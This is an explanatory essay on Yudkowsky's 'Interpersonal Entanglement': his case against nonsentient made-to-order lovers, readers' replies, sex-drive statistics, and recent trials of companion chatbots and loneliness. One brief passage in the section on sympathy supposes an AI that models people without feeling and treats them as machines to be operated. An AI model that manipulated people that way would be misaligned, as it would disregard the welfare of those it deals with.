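# Yudkowsky's "Interpersonal Entanglement" and the question of artificial partners after the Singularity

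## The essay and its place in Fun Theory

*Interpersonal Entanglement* is a short essay about love and sex in the far future by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher. He published it on 20 January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and it is now on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded soon afterwards. The essay is set after the Singularity, here meaning the point at which smarter-than-human AI remakes the world and gives people near-total control over their surroundings and bodies. Anyone could then have a lover made to order. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a terrible idea for people to give each other up for made-to-order lovers that have no minds.

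The LessWrong wiki lists the essay as one of 26 posts in *The Fun Theory Sequence*, which Yudkowsky wrote between December 2008 and January 2009. The next post is "Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story in which an AI creates partners who do have minds. He published it on 21 January, one day after the essay.

### What Fun Theory asks

Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make life worth living once technology can satisfy most wants. The wiki entry *Fun Theory* lists questions such as how much fun there is in the universe and whether we will ever run out. These questions have a serious purpose, because opponents of life extension and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) often argue that a very long life in a perfect world would be unbearably dull. In *The Uses of Fun (Theory)*, from early January 2009, Yudkowsky named the bioethicist Leon Kass, who had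 chaired George W. Bush's council on bioethics, as one such opponent. He also quoted George Orwell, who doubted that anyone wanted to live in the hygienic utopias of H. G. Wells. Yudkowsky saw a practical problem in Orwell's complaint, since people may lose the will to build a future if every picture of it looks like a bad place to live.

Yudkowsky also wanted to show how many separate things make up a good future, and this purpose matters more for the essay on love. The wiki entry lists beauty, pleasure, love, company, learning and challenge, and warns against maximizing only one of them. The guide to the sequence, in a copy posted by the LessWrong editor PeerInfinity, argues that if a good life has many parts, a powerful AI with random goals would almost certainly leave a galaxy worthless, so its builders have to choose its goals with great care.

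Yudkowsky (2002) had already taken up the question of boredom in *Singularity Fun Theory*. He looked for at least one kind of enjoyment that could never run out, and settled on solving new and complex problems with real emotional involvement at every stage. But beings who can edit their own minds can separate a pleasure from the activity it came with. They could take the emotional machinery that makes sex pleasurable and attach it to a Rubik's Cube. He objected that the Cube is probably less complex than sex and is "a one-player game", and he raised both points again in 2009.

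The 2002 piece also has a case much closer to an artificial partner. In it, someone relives episodes of *The X-Files* as Agent Scully and gets to save her partner Mulder's life, while an AI controls Mulder like a puppet. The player knows that nobody is there, but has rearranged their emotions to be just as desperate to save him as if someone were. Yudkowsky suspected that this crossed the line from emotional engineering into self-delusion, and said he would rather have a game with other real players.

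By 2009 Yudkowsky was using the word "eutopia" for the future he wanted, one that is really good to live in, unlike the dull or repellent perfect societies of much utopian writing. *Eutopia is Scary*, from 12 January of that year, calls utopia "reassuring, unsurprising, and dull" and says that eutopia frightens people because it is better than what they know. His example is Benjamin Franklin, who, if brought to the early twenty-first century, would probably agree that life had improved but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky added that most possible changes are for the worse, and he called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs.

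In the same post, he described trying to write fiction set in a eutopia and feeling something like revulsion at the indulgence of a world that fitted him but probably wouldn't fit others as well. So he added arguably good ideas that offended him, such as a society that keeps science out of public talk for the same reason people don't give away the end of a film. He did not apply this to romance there, but a lover built to one person's specification is a nearly pure case of a world that fits one person.

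The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a book on the wider subject, *Deep Utopia*. According to *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom regards most earlier utopias as shallow because their inhabitants still face scarcity and disease and only handle them better. Yudkowsky's essay starts after these material problems are gone.

### The volcano lair and the million years

The utopia that Yudkowsky criticizes in the essay comes from an internet chat channel, where a user called reedspacer remarked that "living in your volcano lair with catgirls" would probably be a vast rise in the standard of living for most of humanity. (Volcano lairs are the hideouts of film villains, and catgirls are young women with cat's ears and often a tail who appear in Japanese comics and animation.) Yudkowsky called this Reedspacer's Lower Bound and used it to test proposed futures. A future should be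 at least as much fun as a volcano lair with catpeople of the appropriate gender, and anyone whose vision falls short should choose the lair instead. He said that this test rules out a surprising number of proposals. He ranked the lair above the Christian Heaven and above the societies of uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novels.

A future that passes the lower-bound test may still be poor. Yudkowsky goes on to criticize half of the bound itself. He objects to the artificial partners but not to the volcano.

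Yudkowsky traces his worry to a conversation with a friend who wanted to spend a million years having sex with catgirls after the Singularity. Yudkowsky told him he would get bored. The friend replied that he would then modify his brain to stop the boredom, and Yudkowsky, by his own account, screamed. A couple of years later, the friend said he had matured a bit and no longer wanted this. Yudkowsky pointed out that the friend had lost interest after two years without having had any catgirls.

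It's a good joke, but little of the argument depends on it, as Yudkowsky more or less admits. He attributes his friend's mistake to ordinary errors of imagination. One is scope insensitivity, in which feelings don't grow with the numbers involved, so a million years seems to matter about as much as a long holiday. Another is picturing the moment of hearing the good news instead of a typical day some time later. The friend was also drawn to one specific fantasy. None of this would count against someone who had thought the matter through and still wanted a mindless lover for an ordinary lifetime. To answer that person, Yudkowsky needs his general objection, which depends on what he means by the word.

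Yudkowsky uses "catgirl" as shorthand for a nonsentient romantic or sexual partner of either sex, with or without feline features. Nonsentient means that the partner is not a person and has no experiences, however lifelike its behaviour. The definition excludes two related cases. Yudkowsky sets aside the creation of sentient beings to staff a volcano lair, which he says raises a whole different class of objections. Existing humans who choose to take on feline form trouble him about as much as lingerie does.

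One reader, Doug, complained in the comments that "catgirl" was the wrong word, since the catgirls of fiction are as sentient as Captain Picard of *Star Trek*, and proposed "fembot". Yudkowsky granted the point about fiction but kept the word, because his friend had wished for a million years with catgirls, not fembots. The exchange highlights a difference between the usual fantasy, which is of a sentient partner, and the essay's subject, which is a lifelike partner that isn't sentient.

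A convincing partner without sentience may not be possible, and Yudkowsky wavered on related questions that same month. On 26 January, in *31 Laws of Fun*, he wrote that powerful nonsentient AIs are probably feasible. Three days later, in *Value is Fragile*, he imagined an agent that makes genuine discoveries but has no consciousness with which to enjoy them. He admitted that he did not quite know this to be possible, since consciousness still confused him to some extent. If convincing romantic behaviour requires conscious experience, then catgirls in his sense cannot exist, and the objections he set aside apply to every designed partner.

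### Boredom, sympathy and the complexity of value

Yudkowsky wrote the essay for people who had been reading him daily, and he leans on ideas that he had set out elsewhere.

The friend's plan to edit out boredom made him scream. Two days before the essay, in *In Praise of Boredom*, he had put boredom beside sympathy and consciousness on a very short list of human qualities, the loss of any one of which would destroy most of the future's expected value. By boredom he means a demand for a steady trickle of novelty at a middle level. People don't tire of breathing, or of thinking as such, but they do tire of the same level of the same video game. A mind without that demand would search for the best experience it could find until further search was no longer worthwhile, and then repeat it. The friend was proposing a small, voluntary version of the extreme case in *Value is Fragile*, where a mind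 with almost every human value except boredom spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience".

Whether switching off boredom would do harm depends largely on what boredom is. Yudkowsky accepts that boredom evolved because it made humans explore, but he claims that people now want novelty for its own sake, much as they want sex when they are using birth control. Someone who thinks boredom is only a signal, useful when there is something better to do and unpleasant otherwise, will see little harm in switching it off when there isn't.

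The word "entanglement" in the essay's title goes back to the previous day's post, *Sympathetic Minds*, where Yudkowsky distinguishes empathy from sympathy. Empathy, in his terms, is a method of prediction. A brain is too complicated to model from scratch, so humans guess what another person will do by making their own brains behave similarly. Sympathy is smiling when the other person smiles and hurting when they hurt, and Yudkowsky says that it "tangles minds together". He suggests that it began with care for relatives and spread to allies, since an organism that winces when its friends wince will avoid making them angry.

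Intelligence doesn't require sympathy. An AI could predict people by modelling them directly, without feeling anything, and would then treat them as machines to be operated. Aliens might have evolved the same way; humans could trade with them and even keep treaties, but would never be their friends. Sympathy is therefore a contingent human trait, and it could disappear in the future. Yudkowsky ties his account to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. The distinction between predicting a mind and sharing its feelings would hold even if that neuroscience were wrong.

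Both posts rest on the thesis of complexity of value, which holds that human values are many and cannot be reduced to one, such as happiness, without great loss. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* says that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that could produce them would be long. The standard illustration is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, freedom, adventure and novelty, and "mutual affection, love, friendship, cooperation".

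*Complexity of value*, a later article that Yudkowsky wrote with other editors, disputes the idea that people want most of these only because they bring happiness. It argues that a really powerful optimizer for happiness would have little use for freedom or friendship, because it could set a large number of brains to maximum happiness directly. Anyone who recoils from that outcome wanted the other items too.

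The same article imagines an AI trying to learn what worthwhile happiness is. The AI's early suggestions include a brain with a wire in the pleasure centre and, after more explanation, a human in a holodeck, a room that simulates whatever its occupant likes. Its teachers then have to explain that they want real relationships, not hallucinated ones, and the AI asks what makes a human relationship good. Each answer adds a fact that the earlier answers did not contain.

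The fragility of value thesis, the more alarming companion to complexity of value, holds that leaving out even a small part of what people value can ruin the result. The wiki compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend. Yudkowsky's fear of catgirls draws on both theses, since he worries that human existence could easily collapse if it lost a single major value. But both theses concern what an AI's designer must specify, and neither settles whether a mindless lover removes a value or only changes how one person pursues it. Yudkowsky also concedes in *Value is Fragile* that not every single loss would destroy all value. He therefore has to argue separately that love between two minds is indispensable.

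### One design rule among thirty-one

Six days after the essay, Yudkowsky condensed the sequence into advice for "the would-be author or futurist" in *31 Laws of Fun*. The 21st and 22nd laws (counting in order, since they are unnumbered) restate *Interpersonal Entanglement*. In the 21st, he says that reducing people's need to deal with one another makes human existence less complex, and he tells the designer to resist offering "artificially perfect sexual/romantic partners". In the 22nd, he concedes that the difficulty is real, since men and women, as groups, do not match what the other sex wants. He asks for small shifts that would make this problem solvable rather than a magic wand that solves it instantly. He adds that Eutopia should be neither easy everywhere nor pointlessly frustrating.

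That last remark applies the 3rd law to love. Yudkowsky writes there that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and that the same is true of a life. The designer should clear away low-quality drudgery to make room for high-quality challenge. Courtship has plenty of both, and on this view a good future would remove the hopeless mismatches but keep the work of getting to know someone who was not built to please.

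Yudkowsky's 17th law, on harmful options, is a general answer to the objection that nobody would have to take a catgirl. He says that offering people a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to those who diligently refuse the offer. If he is right, knowing that an easier lover was always available would change courtship even for couples who never went near an artificial partner. He offers no evidence beyond the idea's plausibility, and people still climb mountains that have cable cars. The 18th law covers temptations so strong that one lapse in a lifetime is enough. Under the 19th, however, stopping people from building a dangerous thing may be too much interference once they are strong enough to build it themselves.

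The 23rd law fits the others less comfortably. Yudkowsky says that tampering with minds is far more fraught than tampering with bodies and environments, so a designer should look first at what a change of environment can do, and then prefer small changes to minds over big ones. A catgirl changes her owner's environment but leaves the owner's brain as it was. The remedy Yudkowsky prefers in the essay, a few psychological nudges to both sexes, does change minds, though only slightly. Taken alone, the 23rd law seems to favour the catgirl. Yudkowsky did not mean any law to stand alone, and he left "the simultaneous solution of all these design requirements" as an exercise for the reader. Still, the case against mindless partners has to rest on what he thinks a person loses when the other mind is missing, rather than on caution about altering people.

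## Yudkowsky's case against mindless partners

In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky states his general objection to nonsentient lovers in a few sentences, using video game terms. Spelled out, the objection has five steps.

1. Sex and romance are one of the main kinds of "multiplayer fun", which people can only have with one another.
2. They are also among the most complex things people do, because each lover has to deal with another brain and, through sympathy, shares its feelings.
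3. A catgirl supplies the same pleasure through something simpler, and so turns sex into a single-player game.
4. Human life could easily become sterile if it lost even one major value.
5. Replacing human lovers with catgirls is therefore a major step in the wrong direction.

### How complex is love?

Nobody in the comments seriously disputed that romance is a main form of multiplayer fun, but there was more resistance to the claim that it is complex. Yudkowsky argues that love combines aspects of being nice to friends and family, negotiating with allies and outsmarting enemies. He expects some readers to answer that calculus is harder, but says people underestimate the complexity of anything involving human intelligence. Most people can tell within a second that a friend is annoyed, without knowing how they do it, whereas they have to work through every step of an integral consciously.

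A commenter called Dave5 ranked parenting and politics above romance but called the rest of the argument good. The objection is more serious than that suggests. Yudkowsky writes that without love between sentient partners "the peak complexity of the human species goes down", but if parenting is the peak, losing romance doesn't lower it. He could argue instead that total complexity goes down, which would still be a step in the wrong direction. Romance would then be one complex good among several, though, and losing it would seem less like a collapse.

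Another reader, who later retracted the comment, thought that romance wasn't complex. They were often helpless with friends, strangers and co-workers, but fought with their partner only about ordinary things, and found that the joys of the relationship outlasted the early period of discovery. Yudkowsky could reply that people who find love easy are the ones least aware of the work their brains do. That may be true, but then no report of an easy relationship could count as evidence against his view. The reply also doesn't address the reader's better point, that a long relationship can stay good after it has stopped being complicated.

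It isn't obvious that a catgirl would be simpler than a human partner, either. By definition her behaviour is lifelike, and the software behind it might be as intricate as a brain. When one reader compared her to a chess computer, Yudkowsky's reply relied more on sympathy and self-deception than on complexity. The essay also fails to separate two features of a catgirl, that she has no mind and that someone made her to suit her owner. Yudkowsky wants to preserve "the complexity and interest of loving someone who isn't tailored to your desires", so tailoring seems to account for much of the lost complexity. A mindless partner built to be difficult would restore much of the challenge, but she would still have no feelings for her lover to share. Yudkowsky treats sympathy as part of the argument from complexity, but it makes a better argument by itself, since it would hold even if love were no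 more complicated than politics.

The word "sterile" puzzled one commenter, who pointed out that it often means clean and safe. Another, Ghatanathoah, explained that Yudkowsky meant barren. A bigger difficulty is that Yudkowsky compares catgirls to the loss of boredom, sympathy, concern for anything outside one's own mind, and the desire to steer one's own life. Each of these losses would change what a person wants, and someone who lost sympathy would lose it for everybody, whereas a man with a catgirl can still sympathize with his sister and his friends. For catgirls to make the species sterile, a large part of humanity would have to choose them and give up human lovers. Yudkowsky thinks that this might happen, because men and women suit each other so badly.

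### The statistical sex problem

Yudkowsky explains the bad fit between men and women through evolutionary psychology, which traces mental traits to what helped our ancestors reproduce. A woman must invest nine months in a baby, and usually much more afterwards, while a man may invest only a few minutes, though many fathers do a great deal. A mother is certain that the child is hers but a father is not, which gives women an incentive to look secretly for better genes elsewhere. Yudkowsky stresses that people don't plan any of this, even subconsciously. These pressures shaped human emotions and left two sexes that attract each other but did not evolve to make each other happy.

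Yudkowsky calls this a "statistical sex problem" because lucky couples escape it. He says each person probably has a soulmate somewhere, "if you don't consider the competition". To support the idea that this problem exists, he claims that histograms of how often men and women want intercourse would not match, and that gay and lesbian couples are happier on average than heterosexual ones.

Yudkowsky was right that men, on average, want sex more. *Sex Drive* (Frankenbach, Weber and colleagues, 2022) combined 211 studies of 621,463 people, measuring how often they think about sex, feel sexual desire and masturbate. This is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, though not the same as how often they want intercourse. Men's sex drive was stronger by 0.69 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people spread around their average). Some of this difference could come from men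 exaggerating or women understating. To estimate how much, the researchers looked at answers that should be about equal among heterosexuals, such as numbers of partners, and found that men's were higher by 0.15. Subtracting this leaves 0.54, which they regard as a lower bound.

The overlap between the sexes gives a better feel for the size of the gap. Suppose that sex drive follows a normal, bell-shaped curve in each sex, that both curves have the same spread, and that the men's average is d standard deviations above the women's. The curves cross halfway between the two averages. The area they share consists of the part of the men's curve below the crossing and the part of the women's curve above it. Each part has area Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. So:

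overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

For d = 0.7, Φ(−0.35) is about 0.363, so the overlap is about 73 percent. Frankenbach and colleagues give the same figure, or 78 percent after correcting for biased answers. They also calculate that 24 percent of women have a stronger sex drive than the average man.

The 73 percent figure is the most that a perfect matchmaker could achieve, given equal numbers of men and women and matching only on sex drive, not the share of actual couples who are well matched. However the matchmaker pairs people, the average gap across all couples stays at 0.7 standard deviations, because it equals the men's average minus the women's. In the other 27 percent of couples, the man's drive would therefore have to be higher by more than two and a half standard deviations on average. Yudkowsky's remark about the competition is correct, at least for a world in which everyone pairs off with someone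 of the other sex.

But people of the same sex also differ a great deal. On the same assumptions, two people picked at random from one sex differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, and a random man and woman by 1.26. Removing the sex difference would reduce the average mismatch in a random couple by only about a tenth. Yudkowsky says the sexes mismatch "on many other dimensions", and small gaps might add up, but sex drive is the example he chose.

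The gap also depends on whom people desire. The researchers found a difference in intensity of 0.67 for desire on first seeing an attractive person, but only 0.27 for desire towards a long-term partner. *Age Effects on Women's and Men's Dyadic and Solitary Sexual Desire* reports similar differences of 0.62 for an attractive person and 0.25 for a partner. At 0.25, men's and women's curves overlap by 90 percent. Much of the mismatch therefore concerns desire for people outside the relationship. Partners' levels of desire may still diverge over time. In *Does Sexual Desire Fluctuate More Among Women than Men?*, which has data from 13 years, men's desire was higher on average and women's varied more around their own average.

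The evolutionary explanation is less secure than the gap itself. Frankenbach and colleagues found no sign that the gap had shrunk over the years and took this as tentative support for an evolutionary view, though they warned that their studies covered a limited period. Conley and Yang (2024), in *Can sociocultural and contextual factors explain gender differences in sex drive?*, interpreted the same findings as a result of women having worse sex than men do. In their reply, *Gender differences in sex drive*, Frankenbach and colleagues agreed that women's sexual experiences are generally more negative and that this could explain part of the gap. If a woman wants less sex because the sex is bad, the obvious remedy is to improve the sex rather than alter her desires.

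Yudkowsky's claim about same-sex couples has much weaker support. He bet that they were happier, searched Google while writing, and reported "yep, looks like it" without naming a study. One commenter suggested that same-sex couples might be happier because they more often work out their own way of living together instead of following a cultural script. The commenter later added that society pushes people toward heterosexual relationships and away from homosexual ones, so two women who become a couple anyway probably want to be together more than the average man and woman do. Either effect could make same-sex couples happier even if men and women were perfectly matched, so the claim, if true, would still be poor evidence of a mismatch between the sexes.

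### Two species

Yudkowsky finds it "all too easy to imagine" that men will retreat to sweet, sexy catgirls and women to "darkly gentle catboys". Men might take the east side of the galaxy and women the west, and the two would go their separate ways as new intelligent species. He calls the prospect "kind of sad". A commenter called Eriol replied with a passage from Tolkien in which Treebeard asks whether the hobbits have seen the Entwives, the lost females of his kind.

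One reader expected only the men to leave, arguing that women mainly want material support and so need a partner who can earn money and own property. This is a crude stereotype, and it makes little sense in a world where nobody needs supporting. Another commenter, elspood, warned more generally that people also differ over politics, religion and food, and that technology could supply them with company that agreed with them on every point, until there was "an echo chamber for every mind".

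If perfect partners really did destroy the bonds between people, they seem more likely to leave billions of individuals on their own than to create two species. Men who had given up women for catgirls would have no romantic ties to one another, and their desires vary so much that no single model would suit them all. Billions of isolated people would be worse than the split Yudkowsky describes. But he gives no reason why people who stop taking human lovers should also stop seeing their mothers, brothers and friends.

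Some readers didn't mind the idea of the sexes splitting up, and one called it an improvement, saying that people should separate if they are happier that way. Ghatanathoah answered that people who separate get only happiness, while people who overcome their differences also get the satisfaction of solving a hard problem. Ghatanathoah made an exception for problems that are impossible or ridiculously hard. The two readers disagreed, roughly, about whether the sexes have such a problem.

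### Nudges and the parliament of shadows

Yudkowsky thinks catgirls would be a way to run away from the sex problem. He bets that "a few psychological nudges in both sexes", to behaviour or desire, could solve 90 percent of the needless frustration in relationships for large parts of the population. One reader accused him of wanting to keep people a little hungry so that they appreciate their food. He accepted this, provided the hunger really was slight, unlike the present mismatch across the whole species. He wanted the two histograms brought close enough to make the sexes less frustrated with each other, but did not insist that they match.

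Yudkowsky gives no basis for the 90 percent figure, and it looks optimistic for sex drive. Halving the gap between the male and female averages from 0.7 to 0.35 standard deviations would raise the overlap between the two distributions from 73 to 86 percent, but the average difference between a random man and a random woman would only fall from 1.26 standard deviations to 1.16. To reach 90 percent, nudges would have to reduce other sources of frustration, such as misunderstanding, by much more.

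In the same comment, Yudkowsky imagined that a "parliament of volitional shadows of the human species, negotiating a la Nick Bostrom" might choose the nudges. The phrase combines two earlier ideas.

"Volitional" comes from his own work on what a powerful AI should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. An AI could extrapolate further, to what Fred would want if he thought for longer and were more the person he wished to be. Yudkowsky proposed that the first powerful AI should do this for all of humanity and look for the wishes on which people's volitions agree. A volitional shadow is presumably a stand-in for what someone would want under those conditions. The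 friend's short-lived wish for catgirls looks a lot like Fred's request for box A.

The parliament comes from Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, posted on January 1, 2009. Bostrom was writing about one person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct. He imagines a parliament where each theory is represented by delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates for an improbable theory can then win on the issues they care about most by conceding others. Someone who gives 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks.

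Yudkowsky replaces the moral theories in the parliament with the shadows of men and women. Both groups more or less agree that men should become better at reading women's minds. Since this would make men more like what women want, the male shadows ask in return that the gap in sex drive be closed more by raising women's desire than by lowering men's.

The bargain divides people too simply into men and women. About a quarter of women already have a stronger sex drive than the average man, and many men have a weaker one than the average woman, so these people might well vote with the other sex. And if Conley and Yang are right about bad sex, the first half of the deal might achieve some of the second, since men who understood women better would probably be better lovers.

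### Who would have to be nudged

The reader who had asked about "sterile" also objected that psychological nudges are "also known as 'modifying your brain'", and that Yudkowsky had screamed when his friend proposed to edit out boredom but was now proposing edits for everybody. Ghatanathoah replied that learning any skill modifies the brain, and that people accept learning a language but not lobotomies. Ghatanathoah could not say exactly what the acceptable changes have in common, but thought Yudkowsky's nudges were closer to learning. Yudkowsky himself said that he tries to imagine "soft and subtle changes", at least to begin with.

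The purpose of an edit seems to matter more here than its size. The friend's edit would have narrowed his life, while the nudges are meant to help people live with someone different from themselves. The objector would be right to say that Yudkowsky is simply approving of edits whose ends he likes, but it is reasonable to judge a change to someone's mind partly by its purpose.

Other remedies leave minds alone. A commenter called Lavender suggested improving men's bodies until the average man was as attractive to women as the average woman is to men. Under the 23rd law in Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun*, this should be tried before any nudge to minds.

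Another reader asked about people who refuse to be nudged. Either they benefit from a correction to the whole species without contributing to it, or someone forces them to take part. The free-riding is not much of a problem. The nudges work on averages, so if a tenth of people refuse, the average shift is about a tenth smaller, and a refuser who finds dating a bit easier harms nobody.

Force is more serious, and Yudkowsky had given reasons against it in a 2004 paper. He wrote that an AI acting on humanity's volition should need more agreement to steer people into one specific future than to rule one out, and that it should "listen carefully for 'no'". A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. These rules were tentative, and in the same paper he moved them from the core of the design to its optional features. He was firmer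 about humans who want to help a friend such as Fred, who should accept Fred's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

The same principle protects people who want catgirls. Yudkowsky ends the essay by admitting he may be prejudiced. He would like humankind to stay together, at least for as far ahead as he can see, but he "can't quite manage to argue" that this wish should bind someone who doesn't share it. One reader, who would happily take a perfectly tailored nonsentient partner, said the post would have been a problem without that line. Yudkowsky could call this reader's wish a mistake, as he did his friend's. If the reader still wanted the catgirl after hearing him out, Yudkowsky would have no argument for forbidding it.

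## The case for mindless partners, and the evidence from AI companions

Someone could consider Yudkowsky's argument and still have good reasons to want a catgirl. A commenter called Steppenwolf gave the best of these reasons in reply to *Interpersonal Entanglement*. He or she began by complaining that Yudkowsky had chosen an easy target, because the friend with the million-year plan had imagined a crude catgirl. Steppenwolf expected a very different partner, and not necessarily a simple one, from someone who got all the philosophy right and knew exactly what a flourishing life would be for them before designing it.

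### The chess argument

Steppenwolf's example is chess against a computer. The program has no mind, but it is trying to win, so it seems odd to call the contest a single-player game. The best human player might even find the computer more interesting than human opponents, and would be right, since the games would be better chess. On this view, the trouble with the catgirls Yudkowsky imagines is that they are too easy, which a good designer could fix.

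Steppenwolf argued that designing a partner for someone's flourishing means searching the space of possible minds for the one that would do them the most good. Humans take up a tiny part of that space, and the best candidates may lie outside that part, beyond the reach of the small nudges that Yudkowsky prefers. Steppenwolf also thought that human empathy was a clumsy product of evolution, so a designed partner's behaviour might look more human than real people's. If so, a rule against replacing human partners could mean giving up a staggering amount of quality of life. Steppenwolf did not claim to know that this was too much to give up, since having a human partner might be worth just as much, and asked only that Yudkowsky not "make the sacrifice look smaller than it actually might be".

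Yudkowsky bases his answer on what the lover feels rather than on complexity. If you sympathize with a catgirl, you have either deceived yourself into caring about a person who doesn't exist or changed the value itself, so that sympathy no longer requires anyone to sympathize with. If you don't, you lose what human lovers share now and whatever technology might add to it, such as the telepathic bonds between lovers in the fiction of Mercedes Lackey and Greg Egan.

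None of this applies to chess. A player who loses to an engine has no false beliefs about it and doesn't need its sympathy, because a good game doesn't depend on the opponent's feelings. A mindless partner could also supply the parts of love that resemble a game, which are the wit, the surprises and the work of winning someone over, and perhaps supply them better than a person could. But lovers also want each other to be happy, and chess has nothing like that. A catgirl can't fulfill this wish, however well it performs, because it is never happy or unhappy.

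Yudkowsky's choice between self-deception and changed values leaves out some cases. People cry over characters in novels without believing the characters are real or changing their own values. But few readers arrange their lives around a character's welfare. Someone who did this for a catgirl for years would be much closer to the self-deception Yudkowsky describes.

Yudkowsky's point about telepathy is fair, because Steppenwolf compares the best possible machine with people much like those alive today. After the Singularity, human partners could improve as well. But Yudkowsky doesn't say how much shared feeling is worth, so he never answers the question of how much people should give up for it.

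The example of chess partly supports both sides. One reader, pnrjulius, objected that an engine leaves you without the chance to play actual friends, and another replied that chess against an AI is "pretty compelling". Engines have been stronger than any human for about two decades, yet people still play one another, and serious players use engines to prepare for human opponents. People might likewise have a catgirl as well as a human lover.

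### Catgirls on the side

The commenter nazgulnarsil thought Yudkowsky was being "remarkably binary" and that mindless partners would make human relationships healthier. A person tempted by someone more attractive than their partner could spend an afternoon in the holodeck and then go home. Another reader suggested that success with simulated women might give men confidence with real ones. Designers could build early catgirls to teach men how to deal with women, which would be far easier than making an ideal partner.

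Yudkowsky's main objection hardly applies to a couple who sometimes use a holodeck, because he warned against turning sex into an "exclusively single-player game". But people might not keep their use occasional. One commenter predicted that the technology would improve until almost everyone chose it.

Another reader pointed out that nobody is locked in. The owner of a volcano lair can leave by private hoverjet at any time and meet someone else who got bored. Even if that takes a million years, very old institutions would be ready to greet them. This reader compared Yudkowsky to an early farmer who worries that grain from a silo isn't real food. The reader granted that the farmer would have been right that cheap food would change what it meant to be human, but likened the change to a chick destroying its egg by hatching.

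The hoverjet is a good answer for people who can still get bored. It doesn't help Yudkowsky's friend, who planned to edit out his boredom and would then have no reason to leave. It also works only if there are people outside to meet, and if nearly everyone stays in, the first person to leave will have little company. A third reader, elspood, wanted a safe way back to other minds and a guarantee that nobody would have a catgirl without knowing what she was. Those conditions are sensible, but a way back doesn't much protect people who no longer want to use it.

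Mike Blume doubted that there was any clear line. He thought that women in pornographic films were already catgirls of a kind, and asked about pop stars, boy bands and characters written to appeal to fans. He argued that the problems don't begin with convincing simulations, and asked where people who worry about them should "dig our trenches". Ghatanathoah replied that most people already judge by what is missing from a person's life. They find it sad when someone has pornography or romance novels and no human relationship, but not when someone in a good relationship watches a little pornography.

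That seems the right test, though it doesn't make every point on the continuum equally safe. A film can't answer and a pop star doesn't know that the fan exists, so a partner that listens, remembers and replies can meet many more of the needs that lead people to seek each other out.

### Happier apart

Some defenders would accept full replacement. The reader who thought men and women should separate if they were happier that way cheered for "secession", and suspected Yudkowsky of falling for what the economist Daniel Klein calls "The People's Romance". Ghatanathoah answered that Klein criticizes people for tolerating intrusive government for the sake of unity, but thinks unity itself is good. The charge doesn't fit Yudkowsky, because he wasn't asking a government to keep the sexes together. Ghatanathoah also compared secession to the break-up of the Roman Empire, which lowered living standards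 by making trade, migration and defence harder. But men and women could still trade with each other if they stopped sleeping together.

Another reader asked why Yudkowsky was so attached to the present arrangement, and whether this was like being sad that living things no longer reproduce by splitting in half. The question is hard to answer if everybody involved is content. Nobody owes anyone romantic love, and few people would tell an unhappy couple to stay together to preserve the species' complexity.

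The argument is weaker when only some people want artificial partners. A man who leaves for a catgirl may be happier, while a woman who would have loved him is worse off. She has no right to him, so her loss doesn't justify stopping him, but it matters as well as his happiness. The size of such losses would depend on whether artificial company takes people away from one another.

### Trials of chatbots

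Researchers have begun to test this with today's chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for 28 days. Participants were asked to use it for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation, which made nine groups. The first version of the paper reported small differences between the groups, but the revised version reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

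In the first version, people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and socialized less with other people. The coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and −0.05 for socializing, on a scale from 0 to 5. But participants chose how long to talk, so those already becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and average use was just over five minutes a day, too little to resemble a romantic relationship.

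*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a smaller but more relevant trial, which compared people who chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, with people who played word games. The trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Participants who most wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

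This is mildly reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. With two equal groups of n people, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. For n = 91, that is roughly 0.4, a fairly large effect for three weeks of chatting.

Researchers found an effect of about that size when they took AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. In the two-week group, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations and the frequency of in-person contact rose by 0.18, relative to the one-day group. Time spent working and general well-being did not change significantly.

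A shift of 0.10 is small. By the overlap formula used earlier for sex drive, two bell curves that far apart share 96 percent of their area. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, but by then 34 percent of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 24 percent of the two-week group, so the later figure is less reliable.

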